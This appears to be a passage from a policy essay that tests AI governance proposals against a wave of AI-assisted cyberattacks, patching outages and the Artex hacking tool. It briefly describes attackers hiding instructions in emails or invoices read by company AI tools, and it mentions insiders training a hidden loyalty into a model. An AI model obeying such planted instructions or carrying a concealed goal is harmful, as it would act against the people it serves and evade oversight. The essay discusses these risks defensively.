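Defenders have used AI to find flaws much faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Every organisation that uses the software must then install the repairs, any of which might break something.

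In November, outages disrupted Microsoft platforms and the systems of American federal agencies, including the Department of Agriculture and the National Security Agency (NSA). Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the disruption to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident. According to Johnson, widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of the outages. Neither Skinner nor Johnson specifically links the NSA's outage to patching. If patching did contribute to it, even an organisation with the NSA's expertise can disrupt its own systems by patching them in a hurry.

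The NCSC wants organisations to install patches on internet-facing systems within hours, and an example with invented numbers shows when that makes sense. Suppose testing a patch takes a week, during which an attacker has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage. Waiting then costs $10,000 on average. If the untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 outage, installing it immediately costs only $2,000 on average. If the outage would instead cost $2 million, the average cost rises to $40,000, and it is better to test first. Taking the system off the public internet during the test might be better still.

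### States, criminals and companies' own AI tools

Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and nation-states use Artex, so traces of the program do not reveal which kind of attacker broke in. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each target, which makes it even harder to identify them by their tools.

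A company can also create a weakness by giving its own AI tools too much authority, so the FBI's December advice includes a small-scale version of joint authorisation. An AI tool that reads emails or invoices from outsiders should be unable to make payments or change records without human approval, because an attacker can hide instructions in the text. This slows the company somewhat, but it gives no one power over anyone else's use of AI. The safeguard fails if the attacker can also fool or impersonate the human.

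### What each framework would have changed

The universal camera surveillance Bostrom describes might have caught some of the attackers, but not those working for a government that ran the cameras. It would also be an extreme measure for stopping attacks that ordinary security could have prevented. However, his argument concerns threats to civilisation, and these attacks were far less serious, so they hardly count against his broader hypothesis.

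The evidence is much more relevant to Suleyman and Bremmer's proposal to let an international board take dangerous models off the internet. Artex's developer voluntarily removed the program on 8 October, after reports of abuse. In early November researchers could still find more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, and the FBI says that copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remain available. Artex is much smaller than a large model and easier to share, but anyone who has downloaded a model can share it too. A board with takedown powers would have gained authority over publishers without stopping the attacks. Early warnings from the board might have helped more than takedowns.

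The attacks support Buterin's emphasis on defence, because a repaired system resists an attack whoever is behind it. But most of the necessary defences already existed and the victims had not installed them, so inventing more defensive technology would not have solved that problem. His proposal to make owners liable for hijacked equipment might have helped.

That liability could also push small companies towards large service providers. Suppose 2,200 companies run their own systems, each with a 5% chance of a breach in a year. On average, 110 of them suffer one. If they all use one provider with a 1% risk, the average falls to 22, but when that provider is breached, all 2,200 lose data at once. The Japanese attack on 13 November looked like that kind of breach. Several competing providers would limit the damage, provided they didn't all depend on the same software.

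Drago and Laine wanted AI to rewrite old, neglected software. Johnson reports that the NCSC and many other experts trace the present weaknesses to decades of neglect. A public programme to rewrite this software would have removed many of those weaknesses. It would concentrate little power if several suppliers did the work, but much more if one AI company rewrote the software for every water utility. Drago and Laine also predicted that crimes short of mass killing would lead to little new policy. The NCSC and the FBI responded mainly with technical advice, but this is weak evidence for the prediction because giving advice is their job.

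Graduated access had already given some defenders powerful models, which probably contributed to the large number of repairs. It did less for organisations that had not installed earlier repairs. The AISI test is better evidence for keeping safeguards on the newest models, because those models broke into a network that followed many of the rules. Restricting them gives defenders some extra months in 2027, but it also lets companies and governments choose who counts as a defender.

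Bengio's public laboratories would have helped little against these attacks. Their purpose is to build AI that can resist very capable hostile systems, but most of the victims needed to install updates and protect their passwords. The laboratories could be more useful if open models become able to find new ways into well-defended networks. The attacks provide almost no evidence about whether several governments could share control of such a laboratory.

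Constitutional checks would not have stopped the attacks either, but they could improve the response. The FBI recommends that computers automatically cut off stolen accounts and infected machines, and that people review these actions afterwards. The same pattern would suit reversible emergency orders. An independent body could examine the evidence behind the FBI's warnings and the official explanations of the November outages, which the public now has to take on trust. Without independent review, a government could exaggerate such threats to gain more control over AI.

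SB 53 would not have covered most of the episode. Its compute threshold applies to models, so it does not cover Artex, and its definition of catastrophe leaves out many computer crimes that people direct. The MONITOR Act's federal licences could delay a new American open model with strong hacking skills, but they would also give officials a veto over its release. The licences would not remove the Chinese models that most Artex users preferred.

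Japan's reporting rule may be the most useful law in the episode. It gave the public early figures without giving the regulator any say over who may use AI. Adding a question about signs of AI use and linking reports of the same attack would make the figures much more informative.

### Why biology is different

A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, and a victim with good backups can restore its data. Defenses against disease, such as vaccines and cleaner air, take far longer to reach everybody. Some old computers may go years without a repair, but a network administrator can at least disconnect them.

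Failures of defence also matter more in biology than in cybersecurity. If criminals make 100,000 attempts to break into computers and defences stop 99%, 1,000 succeed, but most victims recover. If 20 groups try to release a pandemic virus and defences stop 95%, one still gets through on average, and one may be enough to start a pandemic.

Biological attacks are easier to defend against than cyberattacks in one respect. A hacking agent can repeat a failed attempt within seconds, while a failed laboratory experiment may set an attacker back weeks and require more materials. Those delays give a DNA supplier or the police some chance to notice. Restrictions on access are therefore more useful in biology than in computing, both because there are more points at which they can work and because a single failure can be so much worse. The NCSC's finding about preventable computer attacks should not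 be treated as an argument for publishing a model that can guide someone through making a virus.

### Attackers who already have the keys

The attacks also provide little evidence about takeovers by powerful people. The criminals had to break into their targets from outside. A president or chief executive who planned a coup with AI would already control the accounts, and could give the orders openly or train a hidden loyalty into a model before anyone else used it. Installing security updates faster would not prevent this. The experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which auditors searched a model for a goal that researchers had deliberately hidden, is more relevant to that danger than the attacks are.
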